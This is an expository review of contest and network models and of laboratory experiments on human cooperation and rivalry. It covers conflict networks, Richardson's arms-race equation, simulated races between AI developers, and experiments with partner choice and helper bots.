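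A larger contest may never settle if the agents all reply at once. Suppose twelve agents each spend 5 on a prize of 120, then choose their best reply to what the others spent. Each then spends 26. Any agent's rivals now spend more than twice the value of the prize in total, so in the next round nobody spends anything. A tiny bid would then win everything, and the bidding starts again. In pools of three with prizes of 30, each agent's spending rises from 5 to 7.3, falls to 6.3, and continues to swing by smaller amounts until it settles at 6.67. This is a crude model because each agent assumes its rivals will repeat their last move, but programs that all respond to the same published results on the same schedule could behave like this.

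### Fighting several rivals at once

An agent in a network may compete with several others for separate prizes. In *Conflict networks*, Franke and Öztürk (2015) model each link as a two-sided contest, and each agent chooses how much effort to put into each contest. Effort lowers an agent's payoff by an amount that depends on its total effort, so fighting one rival harder increases the loss from fighting the others.

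Suppose the cost is the square of total effort, each agent has *d* rivals, and every contest has a prize of *v*. If all agents put effort *x* into each contest, a little more effort against one rival adds winnings at a rate of *v*/(4*x*) and costs at a rate of 2*dx*. Setting these equal gives *x* = √(*v*/8*d*), and an agent's total effort is *d* times that, or

√(*dv*/8).

With a prize of 8 in each contest, an agent with one rival makes a total effort of 1. An agent with four rivals makes a total effort of 2, or 0.5 against each, and one with nine rivals makes a total effort of 3. Cortes-Corrales and Gorny (2018), in *Generalising Conflict Networks*, find that with other cost functions too, total effort rises but effort in each contest falls when every agent has more rivals.

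The extra effort comes from the extra prizes. At each of these degrees, the agents' costs add up to a quarter of the prize money, so by that measure the better-connected agents do not compete any harder. If an agent's total stake is fixed at 8, a second rival only splits it into two prizes of 4, and the agent's effort stays at 1 however many rivals it has. To predict whether more links will increase conflict, an operator should therefore first check whether each link adds a new prize.

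The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula, so the four sealed triangles and the ring of twelve produce the same effort. The two arrangements respond differently when one agent changes. Cortes-Corrales and Gorny (2024), in *How strength asymmetries shape multi-sided conflicts*, gave an example of four agents who all fight each other. When one agent came to value victory over a particular rival ten times as highly, it more than doubled its effort against that rival. The rival fought back less and put more effort into fighting the other two, who also fought each other harder. Total effort rose by only 0.6 per cent, partly because the cost function was so steep that the agents had little room to increase their total.

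The same study found that making one agent more effective, so that each unit of its effort counted for five, reduced total effort by about 2 per cent. The others put less effort into fighting the strong agent and more into fighting each other. Weakening an agent had the same side effects. These effects fade with distance along a chain of conflicts and cannot reach an agent in a separate pool.

Removing a conflict can increase the total effort put into fighting. Franke and Öztürk show that this happens in some networks when two rivals settle peacefully. For example, suppose two hubs fight each other, and each also fights 25 leaves that have no other rivals. With the squared cost above, ending the fight between the hubs raises total effort by about 0.6 per cent. Each hub had been spreading its effort across 26 fights, so with one fewer it fights each leaf harder. The leaves fight harder in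 response, and the extra effort from all fifty outweighs what the hubs save. Cutting a link between two agents therefore won't necessarily reduce the total effort they and their other rivals put into fighting.

Contests can also be linked to each other. In *Interconnected Conflict*, two rivals compete for several prizes, and effort on one spills over to others, as advertising in one medium can help sales in another. The rivals shift their effort to exploit the spillovers, but their total effort and their chances of winning stay the same whatever the pattern of links. This result covers only two rivals. All these calculations also assume that agents find the best allocation, but they may not. *Testing Predictions in Weighted Networks with the Dirichlet Covariate Model* (Cortés-Corrales and Rojo Arjona, 2019) reports a laboratory test in which people with three rivals strayed 35 to 44 per cent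 further from the prediction than people with two.

### Richardson's arms-race equation

An agent in a contest stops spending when the prize no longer justifies it. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson modelled arms races in which each side simply reacts to the other's arms. In a network version of his equation, the effort *x* of each agent changes at the rate

*r* × (sum of its rivals' efforts) − *s* × *x* + *g*.

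Here *r* measures how strongly an agent reacts to each rival, *s* measures how strongly the burden of its own effort holds it back, and *g* is a constant pressure to do more, such as a grievance or an instruction to win. This model fits the definition of competitive escalation more closely than contest theory does, because each agent raises its effort in direct response to its rivals.

If every agent has *k* rivals, effort settles at *g*/(*s* − *rk*) when *rk* is less than *s* and grows without limit otherwise. The results below use *r* = 0.1, *s* = 0.5 and *g* = 1.

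| Network | Rivals per agent | Effort per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1 | 2.5 |
| Pools of three, or a ring of twelve | 2 | 3.3 |
| Pools of four, or any linked network of degree three | 3 | 5 |
| Pools of five | 4 | 10 |
| Pools of six | 5 | Never settles |
| One group of twelve | 11 | Never settles |

In pools of six, the reaction to rivals and the burden of effort cancel out, so effort rises by one unit per unit of time. In the group of twelve, the reaction outweighs the burden, and effort eventually doubles about every 1.2 units of time.

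Each additional rival raises effort by more than the last. Going from two to three rivals adds 1.7 units of effort per agent, and going from three to four adds 5. Small pools keep effort lower here by limiting the number of rivals, and a linked network can do the same. In the twelve-node Frucht graph mentioned earlier, each agent has three rivals, so the threshold is the same as for three pools of four, and agents also settle at 5 units of effort.

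When agents have different numbers of rivals, the threshold depends on the network's largest eigenvalue. If every agent starts with a positive number and repeatedly replaces it with the sum of its rivals' numbers, this eigenvalue is the average factor by which the numbers eventually grow per step. Escalation is unbounded when *r* times the eigenvalue reaches *s*. If everyone has *k* rivals, the eigenvalue is *k*. In a star with 25 leaves, the numbers grow 25-fold every two steps, because the hub adds up 25 leaves and each leaf then takes the hub's number. The eigenvalue is therefore √25 = 5, and this star never settles. Its agents have fewer than two rivals on average, so an operator who checked only the average number of links would miss the danger.

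Separation limits how many agents respond when one becomes more aggressive, but it doesn't reduce the total response. If *g* doubles for one agent, total effort rises by 3.3 units in both the four triangles and the ring of twelve. In the triangles, the agent adds 2.2 and its two rivals add 0.56 each, while the other nine agents don't react. On the ring, the agent adds almost as much, its neighbours add 0.46 each, the next pair add 0.10 each, and agents further away add very little.

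Adding a link between pools raises total effort, and raises it more when the pools are close to the threshold. If one agent in a pool of five gains a rival in another pool of five, the two rivals rise from 10 to 15 and their eight pool-mates rise to 12.5, which increases total effort by 30 per cent. Between two pools of three, the same link adds 14 per cent. If a single link joins a calm pool to one that is already escalating without limit, the calm pool will escalate without limit too. In the evolutionary models, by contrast, a single link between groups could make cooperation possible.

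The threshold depends on degree because agents react to the sum of their rivals' efforts. If they reacted just as strongly to the average instead, everyone in the table would settle at 2.5, including the group of twelve. Only data can show which rule fits. An agent that defends itself against every attacker separately probably reacts to something like the sum, while one that tries to keep up with its competitors may react to the average or only to the leader.

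The links in this equation are partly information links, since an agent can react only to effort that it observes or is affected by. Hiding agents' spending from one another may therefore stop the chain of reactions, even if they still compete for a shared prize. Agents in any real system eventually run out of money or computing time, so the equation can at best describe the early part of a race, before those limits take effect.

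### Simulated races between AI developers

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) simulates rivalry on several kinds of network. The players are companies or teams that develop AI, not AI agents. Each player races each of its neighbours separately to complete a number of development steps, and is either always safe or always unsafe. A safe player pays 1 in each round for precautions. An unsafe player skips this expense and moves faster, but may lose its income in a round if customers find out, and may lose everything in a disaster.

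In the short race, the first to complete 100 steps wins a prize of 10,000, and players share an income of 4 from intermediate products in each round. Suppose unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast, customers find them out half the time, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. A player's average payoffs per round are then roughly these:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player is safe | 51 | 2 |
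| Player is unsafe | 76 | 38 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which being safe counts as cooperating. At this speed, theory predicts that in a population where everyone races everyone, individual and collective interests conflict when the risk of disaster is between 33 and 78 per cent. Below that range, the players are collectively better off being unsafe, and above it, safety spreads without intervention.

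The researchers compared 100 players who all raced each other, 1,024 players on a grid with four neighbours each, and scale-free networks of 1,000 players with four neighbours on average, where a few hubs took part in a great many races. At each step, a randomly chosen player compared its total payoff with that of a random neighbour and was more likely to copy the neighbour if the neighbour had earned more. Players therefore raced and copied the same neighbours.

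The grid made almost no difference, whether each player had four neighbours or eight. In the earlier models, local clusters could protect cooperators only under some updating rules. Here players compete directly with the neighbours they race against, which probably cancels most of the advantage of being near other safe players, much as birth-death updating does.

Scale-free networks markedly reduced unsafe behaviour in the short race, especially when a player's neighbours were often neighbours of each other, but they did not remove the dilemma entirely. Hubs tended more towards safety than other players, and the payoffs may explain this. An unsafe hub with safe neighbours earns 76 per race, but its success leads them to copy it, which lowers its earnings towards 38. A safe hub's earnings rise towards 51 per race as its neighbours copy it. Hubs add up their payoffs from many races, so their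 neighbours often copy them, and safe hubs keep their advantage for longer.

When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each player's payoff by its number of neighbours, the scale-free networks behaved much like the grid and the fully connected population. As in the conflict networks and the arms-race equation, the outcome depends on whether the effects of each link add up. If each race brings in new money, a hub earns enough that its neighbours imitate it. If a developer must divide a fixed market among its races, or each additional race is costly to maintain, the benefit of the network may disappear.

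The long race took a million steps, so income from intermediate products mattered far more than the prize. In the model, moderate risk-taking could then be better for everyone than constant caution. Hubs promoted this risk-taking, and scale-free networks produced more unsafe behaviour. The increase was usually an improvement, but it occasionally occurred where safety would have been better.

The researchers also made some players permanently safe, starting with those that had the most links. In the short race, unsafe behaviour fell sharply as the hubs were made safe, fell a little more when the best-connected of the remaining players were added, and then levelled off. In the long race, making only the largest hub safe, one player in 1,000, usually turned the whole population safe, including in cases where more risk-taking would have been better for everyone. But where all the players raced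 each other, making 10 per cent of them permanently safe had very little effect on the rest.

Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that regulators could concentrate on a few highly connected developers. The simulations support this for developers who copy successful neighbours, but a company that only competes with a safe hub has no reason in this model to become safe itself. The players also cannot respond to a rival's last move, so unsafe behaviour spreads only through imitation, not retaliation. The simulations compare different linked networks and never divide the players into separate pools. Their main finding concerns how unequally the links are distributed.

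## Experiments on human cooperation in groups and networks

The closest test of sealed pools against a linked network with human players found no reliable difference between them. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) had 24 people at a time play a public goods game on one of five networks, in which every player had five neighbours. The networks ranged from four sealed groups of six to random links across all 24 players. The three in between were two sealed groups of twelve, a ring of four clusters, and a version of that ring with some links swapped at random.

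In each of ten rounds, players received 10 points and decided how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied each contribution and split it equally among the contributor and their five neighbours. Players then saw each neighbour's contribution, but not the neighbour's earnings. The five networks looked the same from any one position because they differed only in who the neighbours' other neighbours were. Sealing the groups therefore limited how far the effects of a choice could spread, but did not change the incentives or the number of neighbours.

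Over 23 sessions, contributions fell from round to round in much the same way on all five networks. The networks differed most clearly in round 8, but even a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six. The experiment could have missed a modest effect, since each network had only three to eight sessions and contributions varied a lot from session to session. The players came from a standing panel of 152 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Many played repeatedly, but experienced players contributed about as much as new ones.

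### Planted contributors and free riders

Suri and Watts had reason to expect more cooperation in the sealed groups, because many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do. In a tightly knit group, such people could sustain each other's contributions. To test this, the researchers secretly replaced four of the 24 players with programs that always contributed everything or always contributed nothing, placed so that nearly every person had exactly one as a neighbour.

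Programs that contributed everything raised people's contributions on every network, and programs that contributed nothing lowered them. These effects were about as large in the random network as in the sealed groups. Two people who had the same program as a neighbour behaved more alike if they were also neighbours of each other. Both gave more when the program contributed everything and less when it contributed nothing, so this similarity had no consistent effect on the average contribution.

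In 20 more sessions, the researchers put four generous programs in two adjacent pairs, so that some people had two generous neighbours and others were two steps away from any program. People with two generous neighbours gave more than people with none but less than people with one, perhaps because they were tempted to free-ride on so much generosity. People two steps away gave slightly less than people in the same positions had given in sessions without programs.

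Fowler and Christakis (2010), in *Cooperative Behavior Cascades in Human Social Networks*, reported that one person's cooperation influences others up to three steps away. Their players met new strangers every round, so the influence spread through a chain of past meetings rather than through lasting links. Suri and Watts found that with lasting links, it stopped after one step. If that is typical, little cooperation would spread between groups even without a boundary. Suri and Watts did not repeat this test with free riders, though, so defection might still spread further than cooperation.

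### Large fixed networks against reshuffled ones

Most other network experiments compare a fixed network with one in which the researchers reshuffle the players every round, so nobody has lasting neighbours. These experiments do not include sealed pools.

Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, imitated Nowak and May's simulation as closely as they could. They put 169 people on a 13 by 13 grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with eight neighbours and had to make the same choice towards all of them. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each. A defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and nobody earned anything from a defector. The same people played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 60 with new neighbours every round, then 58 more with fixed neighbours.

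Over half of the players cooperated at the start, but the rate fell to a low level within about 25 rounds. It stayed around 20 per cent while the researchers reshuffled the players. When neighbours became fixed again, it rose to 32 per cent and then fell back. People seem to have tried to establish cooperation whenever they had lasting neighbours, but they failed both times.

The same people went through all three stages in order, so what they learned in one stage could affect the next. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) avoided this problem by analysing an experiment with different people in each condition. The experiment had 400 players in groups of 16, each group on its own four-by-four grid. In fifteen groups, players kept the same neighbours for 25 rounds, and in the other ten they got new neighbours every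 round. Cooperation declined in both conditions, with no significant difference between them.

Scale-free networks, which have a few hubs, seemed more promising because simulations had found them especially good for cooperation. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, recruited 1,229 students from 42 Spanish high schools. They put 625 on a grid where each person had four neighbours, and 604 on an irregular network where each had between two and sixteen. The payoffs had the same 7, 10 and 0 pattern as before.

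Cooperation followed nearly the same course on both networks. It started at about 60 per cent, dropped quickly to about 40 and then drifted down to about 30. When the researchers reshuffled the neighbours in a second stage, cooperation was low throughout. Well-connected students did not cooperate noticeably more or less than others, although there were too few of them to draw a firm conclusion.

### What people respond to

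In the models where clusters protect cooperators, players copy neighbours who earn more. The 2010 experiment gave no good evidence that people do this. More than 70 per cent of choices matched what the top-earning neighbour had just done, but most people were defecting and the top earner was usually a defector, so anybody who defected for any reason would usually look like an imitator. When Grujić and colleagues randomly rearranged the players' positions in the data, which should remove any match due to real imitation, the match was about as good as before. They also simulated players who did copy the top earner on the same grid, and cooperation ended up either near 100 per cent or at zero, never near the level that people reached.

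The same check on the 400 players in smaller groups found slightly more matching than expected by chance. These players were also more likely to switch strategies when the other strategy was earning much more. So people may imitate a little, but far less consistently than the models require.

People responded more clearly to what their neighbours did. After cooperating, they were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had cooperated. After defecting, they were no more likely to cooperate if many neighbours had, and sometimes less likely. Grujić and colleagues call this moody conditional cooperation, because a player's own last choice matters as much as the neighbours' choices. In the first stage of their experiment, they classed 125 of the 169 players as conditional cooperators, 41 as people who always or mostly defected, and three as people who always or mostly cooperated.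 By the last stage, the number of conditional cooperators had fallen to 91, and the number who always or mostly defected had risen to 69.

An invented example shows why the network might not matter to such players. Suppose someone who has just cooperated does so again with a probability of 30 per cent plus half the share of neighbours who cooperated. For someone who has just defected, the probability is 20 per cent minus a tenth of that share. If cooperators make up a share *x* of everybody's neighbours, the share in the next round is

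*x*(0.3 + 0.5*x*) + (1 − *x*)(0.2 − 0.1*x*) = 0.2 + 0.6*x*².

Cooperation starts at 60 per cent, falls to 42, 30, 26 and then 24 per cent, and settles at about 23. The formula does not include the number of neighbours or the payoffs. A network can change the result only if cooperators have noticeably more cooperating neighbours than defectors do, which requires clusters.

These players are bad at forming clusters. In Nowak and May's model, clusters grow because defectors at the edge copy higher-earning cooperators, but a moody player at the edge who has defected has no tendency to copy them. Clusters also break up because people sometimes defect even when all their neighbours cooperate. Grujić and colleagues simulated several updating rules fitted to the choices of their 400 players. A fixed grid made no difference under any of these rules, even in much larger populations.

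*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues, 2012) predicted this outcome before the large experiment with Spanish students. In its model, a mix of cooperators, defectors and moody players cooperated as much on very different networks as in a population where everyone meets everyone. The model did not predict the slow decline in cooperation over later rounds. The researchers suspect that some moody players became permanent defectors, which would fit the shrinking group of conditional cooperators in the 2010 experiment.

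### When fixed links sustained cooperation

Experiments before 2014 seemed to show that fixed networks do not increase human cooperation. Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, suspected that those experiments had used payoffs too low to meet the degree rule, which requires a benefit-to-cost ratio above the number of neighbours.

Each participant had two, four or six neighbours on a ring. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 20, 40 or 60 points, so the benefit-to-cost ratio was 2, 4 or 6. As in the grid experiments, participants made one choice for all their neighbours. They then saw what each neighbour had done and earned.

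The first experiment involved 109 students at Yale, who had two neighbours each and a ratio of 6. Over 50 rounds, cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed and declined when the researchers reshuffled them. The second experiment involved 1,163 people online and covered all nine combinations of ratio and number of neighbours, for 15 rounds each. After some initial adjustment, cooperation held steady in the three combinations where the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours. It kept falling in the other six, and a ratio equal to the number of neighbours was no better than a lower one.

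When the ratio was high enough, cooperators also formed clusters, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. The clusters lasted partly because cooperators inside them were less likely to switch to defection. A cooperator whose neighbours all cooperated switched 5.1 per cent of the time when the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours, and 14.1 per cent otherwise.

This is good evidence that fixed links can help, but weaker evidence for the theory behind the rule. Rand and colleagues point out that the same threshold follows from a simpler motive. A cooperator with four neighbours gives up 40 points. If the benefit is 60, one cooperating neighbour leaves the cooperator 20 points ahead. If it is 40, the cooperator breaks even, and if it is 20, the cooperator loses 20. People who keep cooperating as long as they don't lose by it would therefore follow the rule without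 copying anyone. Some kinds of imitation also would not predict these results. Under the imitation rule whose threshold is two more than the number of neighbours, two of the three successful combinations would only just reach it.

Fixed neighbours also allow people to reward and punish each other over time, which could sustain cooperation even without clusters. Repeated interaction can't be the whole explanation, because cooperation fell in the six other combinations, where neighbours were also fixed. But a higher benefit could still make a good relationship more worth maintaining. When the researchers controlled for the ratio itself, the difference in cooperation in the final round was still statistically significant, but only just (p = 0.047).

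### Whether the results conflict

The degree rule predicts most of the earlier failures, but it is harder to reconcile with the large study of Spanish students and with an experiment by Kirchkamp and Nagel (2007). *Naive learning and cooperation in network experiments* compared spatial structures with "spaceless" ones, using neighbourhoods of different sizes. Simple imitation predicts more cooperation in the spatial structures, but Kirchkamp and Nagel found that people may hardly imitate at all. Their working paper, *Learning and cooperation in network experiments*, attributes the lower cooperation they observed to this lack of imitation.

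The table uses the benefit-to-cost ratios that Rand and colleagues calculated for the other experiments. Where a game had no separate benefit and cost, they used a more general formula that plays the same role.

| Experiment | Neighbours each | Benefit-to-cost ratio | Players saw neighbours' earnings | Cooperation lasted on fixed links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suri and Watts | 5 | 2.67 | No | No |
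| Grujić and colleagues, groups of 16 | 4 | 3 | Yes | No |
| Grujić and colleagues, grid of 169 | 8 | 5.67 | Yes | No |
| Kirchkamp and Nagel, smaller neighbourhoods | 4 | 5 | Yes | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, grid | 4 | 5.67 | Yes | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, irregular network | 3.13 on average | 5.67 | Yes | No |
| Rand and colleagues, ratio above number of neighbours | 2 or 4 | 4 or 6 | Yes | Yes |
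| Rand and colleagues, other combinations | 2, 4 or 6 | 2, 4 or 6 | Yes | No |

Rand and colleagues offer explanations for both exceptions. Kirchkamp and Nagel did not tell players how the payoffs worked, so people may have experimented a lot to find out, and experimenting breaks up clusters. The Spanish students were younger than Rand and colleagues' players and may also have experimented more. The Spanish study had 1,229 players but only one run on each of its two networks, so it provides two independent observations.

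The argument about random switching is plausible. With four neighbours, a 5.1 per cent chance that a player switches at random raises the required ratio from 4 to 4.99, and somewhat more switching could raise it above the 5.67 in the Spanish experiment. But how often people switch at random seems to depend on how well cooperation is going. Cooperators in Rand and colleagues' own experiment defected at random much less often in the favourable conditions. It is therefore hard to tell whether the Spanish students' switching caused cooperation to fail or resulted from its failure.

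The irregular network is weaker evidence against the rule than the grid is, because the average number of links is a poor guide to the threshold when some people have sixteen links and others have two. The experiments conflict less than their titles suggest, though the result from the grid of 625 students is still hard to reconcile with the rule. Repeating that experiment with several independent grids and a higher benefit would resolve much of the disagreement.

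By Allen and colleagues' formula, cooperation in a linked network of 24 players with five neighbours each needs a ratio of about 7.9, and no ratio is high enough in sealed groups of six. At 2.67, the formula predicts that cooperation will fail in both, which is what Suri and Watts found. Their experiment shows that joining or separating groups makes little difference when cooperation is failing anyway. It does not show whether a linked network would sustain more cooperation than sealed groups at a higher ratio, such as 10. Rand and colleagues' ring experiments did not test this either, because they never split the players into pools.

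### When people choose their partners

In all these experiments, the researchers fixed the links between players. *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) reports an experiment in which some players could change them. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) describes the design and analyses the data further. Groups of about 20 people started with a fifth of all possible links. Cooperating cost 50 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 100. After each round, the researchers picked some pairs at random and told one member of each pair what the other had just done. That person could then cut the link between them, or create one if there was none.

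Cooperation declined when links were fixed or when the researchers picked only 10 per cent of pairs per round, but it stayed high when they picked 30 per cent. People tended to cut links with defectors and form links with cooperators, so people who defected risked losing partners.

Suppose a player in this game has four neighbours, three of whom cooperate. If the player cooperates too, the player gives up 200 points and receives 300. On a fixed network, the player can stop helping the defector only by defecting, which also denies each of the three cooperators 100 points and may provoke them to defect. If the player can cut the link to the defector instead, the player saves 50 points per round, the defector loses 100 and the cooperators lose nothing. Defecting would still earn more in the current round, 300 points rather than 150, but it could lead the three cooperators to cut their own links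 to the player, who would then lose that income.

The advantage is large because people in these experiments must treat all their neighbours alike. If they could cooperate with some neighbours and not others, they could punish a defector without cutting links, and fixed networks might do better than they have so far.

Jordan and colleagues also found that defectors in the fixed networks were more likely to start cooperating if more of their neighbours cooperated. Three earlier experiments on fixed networks had found no such effect, but players in those experiments could see their neighbours' earnings, unlike the players in Jordan and colleagues' study. Jordan and colleagues suggest that seeing defection pay better discouraged defectors who might otherwise have copied their cooperating neighbours. Rand and colleagues (2014) take nearly the opposite view. They argue that people who can't see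 earnings can't imitate successful neighbours, so a fixed network shouldn't sustain cooperation even at a high ratio. The two groups of studies differ in too many other ways to decide between these views.

Cooperation also depends on how quickly people can change partners. In *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013) studied 1,529 people in 90 networks and found a "Goldilocks" effect, in which cooperation was highest when links could change neither too slowly nor too quickly. When change was too slow, people kept many links, even to defectors.

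### Bots that suggested new partners

The most informative experiment on partner choice varied which links people could change. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) studied 1,024 people in 64 networks of 16. Cooperating cost 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents. Each round, the researchers gave a random 5 per cent of pairs a chance to make or break a link.

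In most groups, they also gave each person one extra neighbour, a simple program, or bot. Bots that only cooperated, or that copied their human neighbour's last choice, did not stop cooperation from declining. Other bots always cooperated and also offered their neighbour an extra chance to change a link with another person. People could refuse these offers. They tested three versions of the offers, each in eight groups. The table compares these groups with eight that had no bots.

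| Extra offers from bots | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in last round |
|---|---|---|
| None (no bots) | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Make or break a link with a random person | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Make a link with a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Break a link with a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

All three kinds of bot made the same number of extra offers, so their effects differed because of which links they offered to make or break. Introducing people to cooperators backfired because defectors could accept the offers too, which left cooperators with more defectors to support. Offers to break links with defectors had the opposite effect, and cooperators clustered together and gradually came to earn more than defectors. Random offers kept cooperation steady, presumably because people were selective about which ones they accepted.

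The rise from 60.4 to 79.4 per cent occurred in eight groups, with 128 of the 1,024 participants. These groups happened to start lower than most, which gave them more room to improve, but they finished well above the average starting level of 68.2 per cent across the main conditions. The effect persisted when people knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them. In eight further groups, a single bot that had five links and used a mix of these strategies also promoted cooperation.

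A higher cooperation rate does not guarantee a better outcome for the group, because a cooperator with fewer neighbours helps fewer people. Breaking links with defectors at first left people with fewer neighbours, but by the last round the number of links had recovered to about the level in groups without bots.

### Sorting by behaviour and dividing at random

An imposed partition cuts links regardless of how people behave. If 60 per cent of a large population cooperates and an organiser divides it into random pools of four, only about 13 per cent of the pools will contain no defector. In the rest, cooperators must either support the defectors or stop cooperating with everyone in their pool. Partner choice also produces separate clusters, but membership depends on past behaviour, and a defector who starts cooperating can rejoin.

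Being able to move away from defectors isn't enough to sustain cooperation. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) had 20 people at a time play on a grid of 64 squares, where they could step to an adjacent empty square after each round. Cooperation fell from about 40 per cent to about 20, as it does on fixed grids. Small clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, as those at the edge tired of being exploited and moved or defected. Players could leave a defector but couldn't stop the defector from following, and they couldn't always see whom they would meet on the next square.

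*Know Thy Neighbor* reports that cooperation in changing networks can suffer when people have to pay for information about their neighbours. In the successful experiments, by contrast, people learned a potential partner's last choice for free before deciding whether to link to them.

An organiser could sort people by separating known defectors from known cooperators, but none of these experiments tried this. The bots came closest, but they only made suggestions, and people decided for themselves whether to cut a link. If an organiser did the sorting, people might cooperate to earn a place in a better pool, much as they did to keep their partners. But if the pools became permanent after the sorting, that incentive would disappear, and each pool would again be a fixed group whose members could respond to a defector only by defecting.

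## Experiments on human rivalry within and between groups

People usually spend more on trying to beat each other than contest theory predicts, and sometimes more than the prize is worth. Splitting one large contest into smaller ones reduces this spending, as the theory predicts. Dividing people into rival teams is riskier, because teammates may then cooperate mainly to defeat the other team.

### One large contest or two small ones

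*Contest Design* (Sheremeta, 2009) compared several ways of arranging the same competition in the laboratory. Four people competed either in a single contest for the whole prize or in two pairs, with half the prize for each pair. The formula for lottery contests predicts that the four will spend a total of three quarters of the prize money in the single contest and half of it in the pairs. They did spend more in the single contest, but they spent significantly more than predicted in both arrangements.

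Sheremeta also kept the four people together and offered several prizes instead of one. They again spent less than on the single prize, as the theory predicts. They spent less when the prizes were equal than when they were unequal.

The overspending seems to depend partly on people's budgets. Sheremeta's doctoral thesis, *Essays on Experimental Investigation of Lottery Contests* (2009), reports that people with larger budgets tended to spend more than predicted and people with smaller ones less. Limiting each person's budget might therefore reduce waste however the organiser divides the contestants.

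The thesis also tests the prediction that a final between the winners cancels the saving from smaller contests. In the experiment, people spent more across both stages than in one large contest. With experience, they overspent less in the first stage, but not in the final.

Overspending is common in lottery contests. The survey *Experimental Research on Contests* (Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee, 2024) reports that it is less consistent in tournaments where the best performance wins, and in two-person auctions where both bidders pay their bids and the higher bidder wins. Researchers have attributed overspending to mistakes, enjoyment of winning and a wish to earn more than others, among other causes.

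Sheremeta's pairs had fewer rivals than the group of four, but they also competed for smaller prizes. In *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests*, Lim, Matros and Turocy (2013) changed only the number of rivals. Groups of two, four or nine people competed for a prize of 1,000 tokens, and each person could spend up to 1,200. They played ten rounds, with new opponents drawn at random each time.

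In theory, each person should spend 250 tokens against one rival, 188 against three and 99 against eight. People overspent in groups of every size, and the average amount each person spent didn't differ significantly with group size. Total spending therefore rose much faster with group size than predicted. The groups of nine spent an average of $29.35 on a $10 prize, so each person paid about $3.26 for a chance of winning worth $1.11 on average.

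The best reply to rivals who spend that much is to spend nothing. More people spent little or nothing in the larger groups, but others spent a great deal, which kept the average up. People in larger groups also learned less from experience. When people in pairs changed their spending, 64.9 per cent of the changes were towards what would have been the best choice in the previous round. In groups of nine the figure was 49.2 per cent, about what random changes would produce. Competition was hard, but there is no sign that it escalated. Opponents changed every round, and spending in the groups of nine drifted slightly downwards.

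Earlier experiments mostly found that individuals spend less when they have more rivals, as the theory predicts. In two of these experiments, the same people faced groups of different sizes, which Lim and colleagues suggest drew their attention to how many opponents they had. People who experience only one group size may not think about the number of opponents.

### When a win affects the winner's neighbours

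In *Contests with network-based externalities*, Boosey and Brown separated the shared prize from the network connecting the competitors. Six people always competed for the same 500 tokens, and everyone could see what all six had invested. The network determined only who else the result affected. The winner's neighbours each lost 400 tokens in one condition and gained 400 in another, while in a third nothing happened to them.

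The researchers placed 330 people in fixed groups of six on four networks. Everyone had five neighbours in the complete network and two in the circle. The star had one hub and five leaves, and the last network had two linked hubs with two leaves each. The table gives predicted and average observed investments in tokens.

| Position | Links | Win harms neighbours: predicted | Observed | Win helps neighbours: predicted | Observed |
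|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of the star | 5 | 207 | 256 | 0 | 72 |
| Complete network | 5 | 125 | 180 | 14 | 54 |
| One of two hubs | 3 | 158 | 213 | 0 | 102 |
| Circle | 2 | 92 | 169 | 47 | 103 |
| Leaf of the star | 1 | 74 | 179 | 80 | 126 |
| Leaf in the two-hub network | 1 | 61 | 168 | 94 | 140 |

When a win had no effect on neighbours, the prediction was 69 tokens for everybody, but average investments ranged from 115 to 161. In the other two conditions, hubs changed their investments in the predicted direction, investing most when a neighbour's win would hurt them and much less when it would help them.

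Having fewer links reduced competition less than the theory predicts. When wins were harmful, people on the circle were predicted to invest 27 per cent less than people on the complete network, but they invested only 6 per cent less, not a significant difference. With only 10 groups on the complete network and 11 on the circle, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

In the star, leaves overspent heavily when wins were harmful, although only a win by the hub could hurt them. Boosey and Brown suggest that some of them were trying to protect the group. A win by the hub costs the five leaves 2,000 tokens between them, while a win by a leaf costs only the hub 400. The hub had about a 22 per cent chance of winning at the average investments, compared with 36 per cent at the predicted ones. That reduces the expected harm to neighbours by about 216 tokens, but the group invested 573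 tokens more than predicted, so the protection wasn't worth the expense.

Some people also like winning for its own sake. After the main rounds, participants could invest in one more contest, for a prize of zero. Those who invested more in it had tended to invest more when the prize was real.

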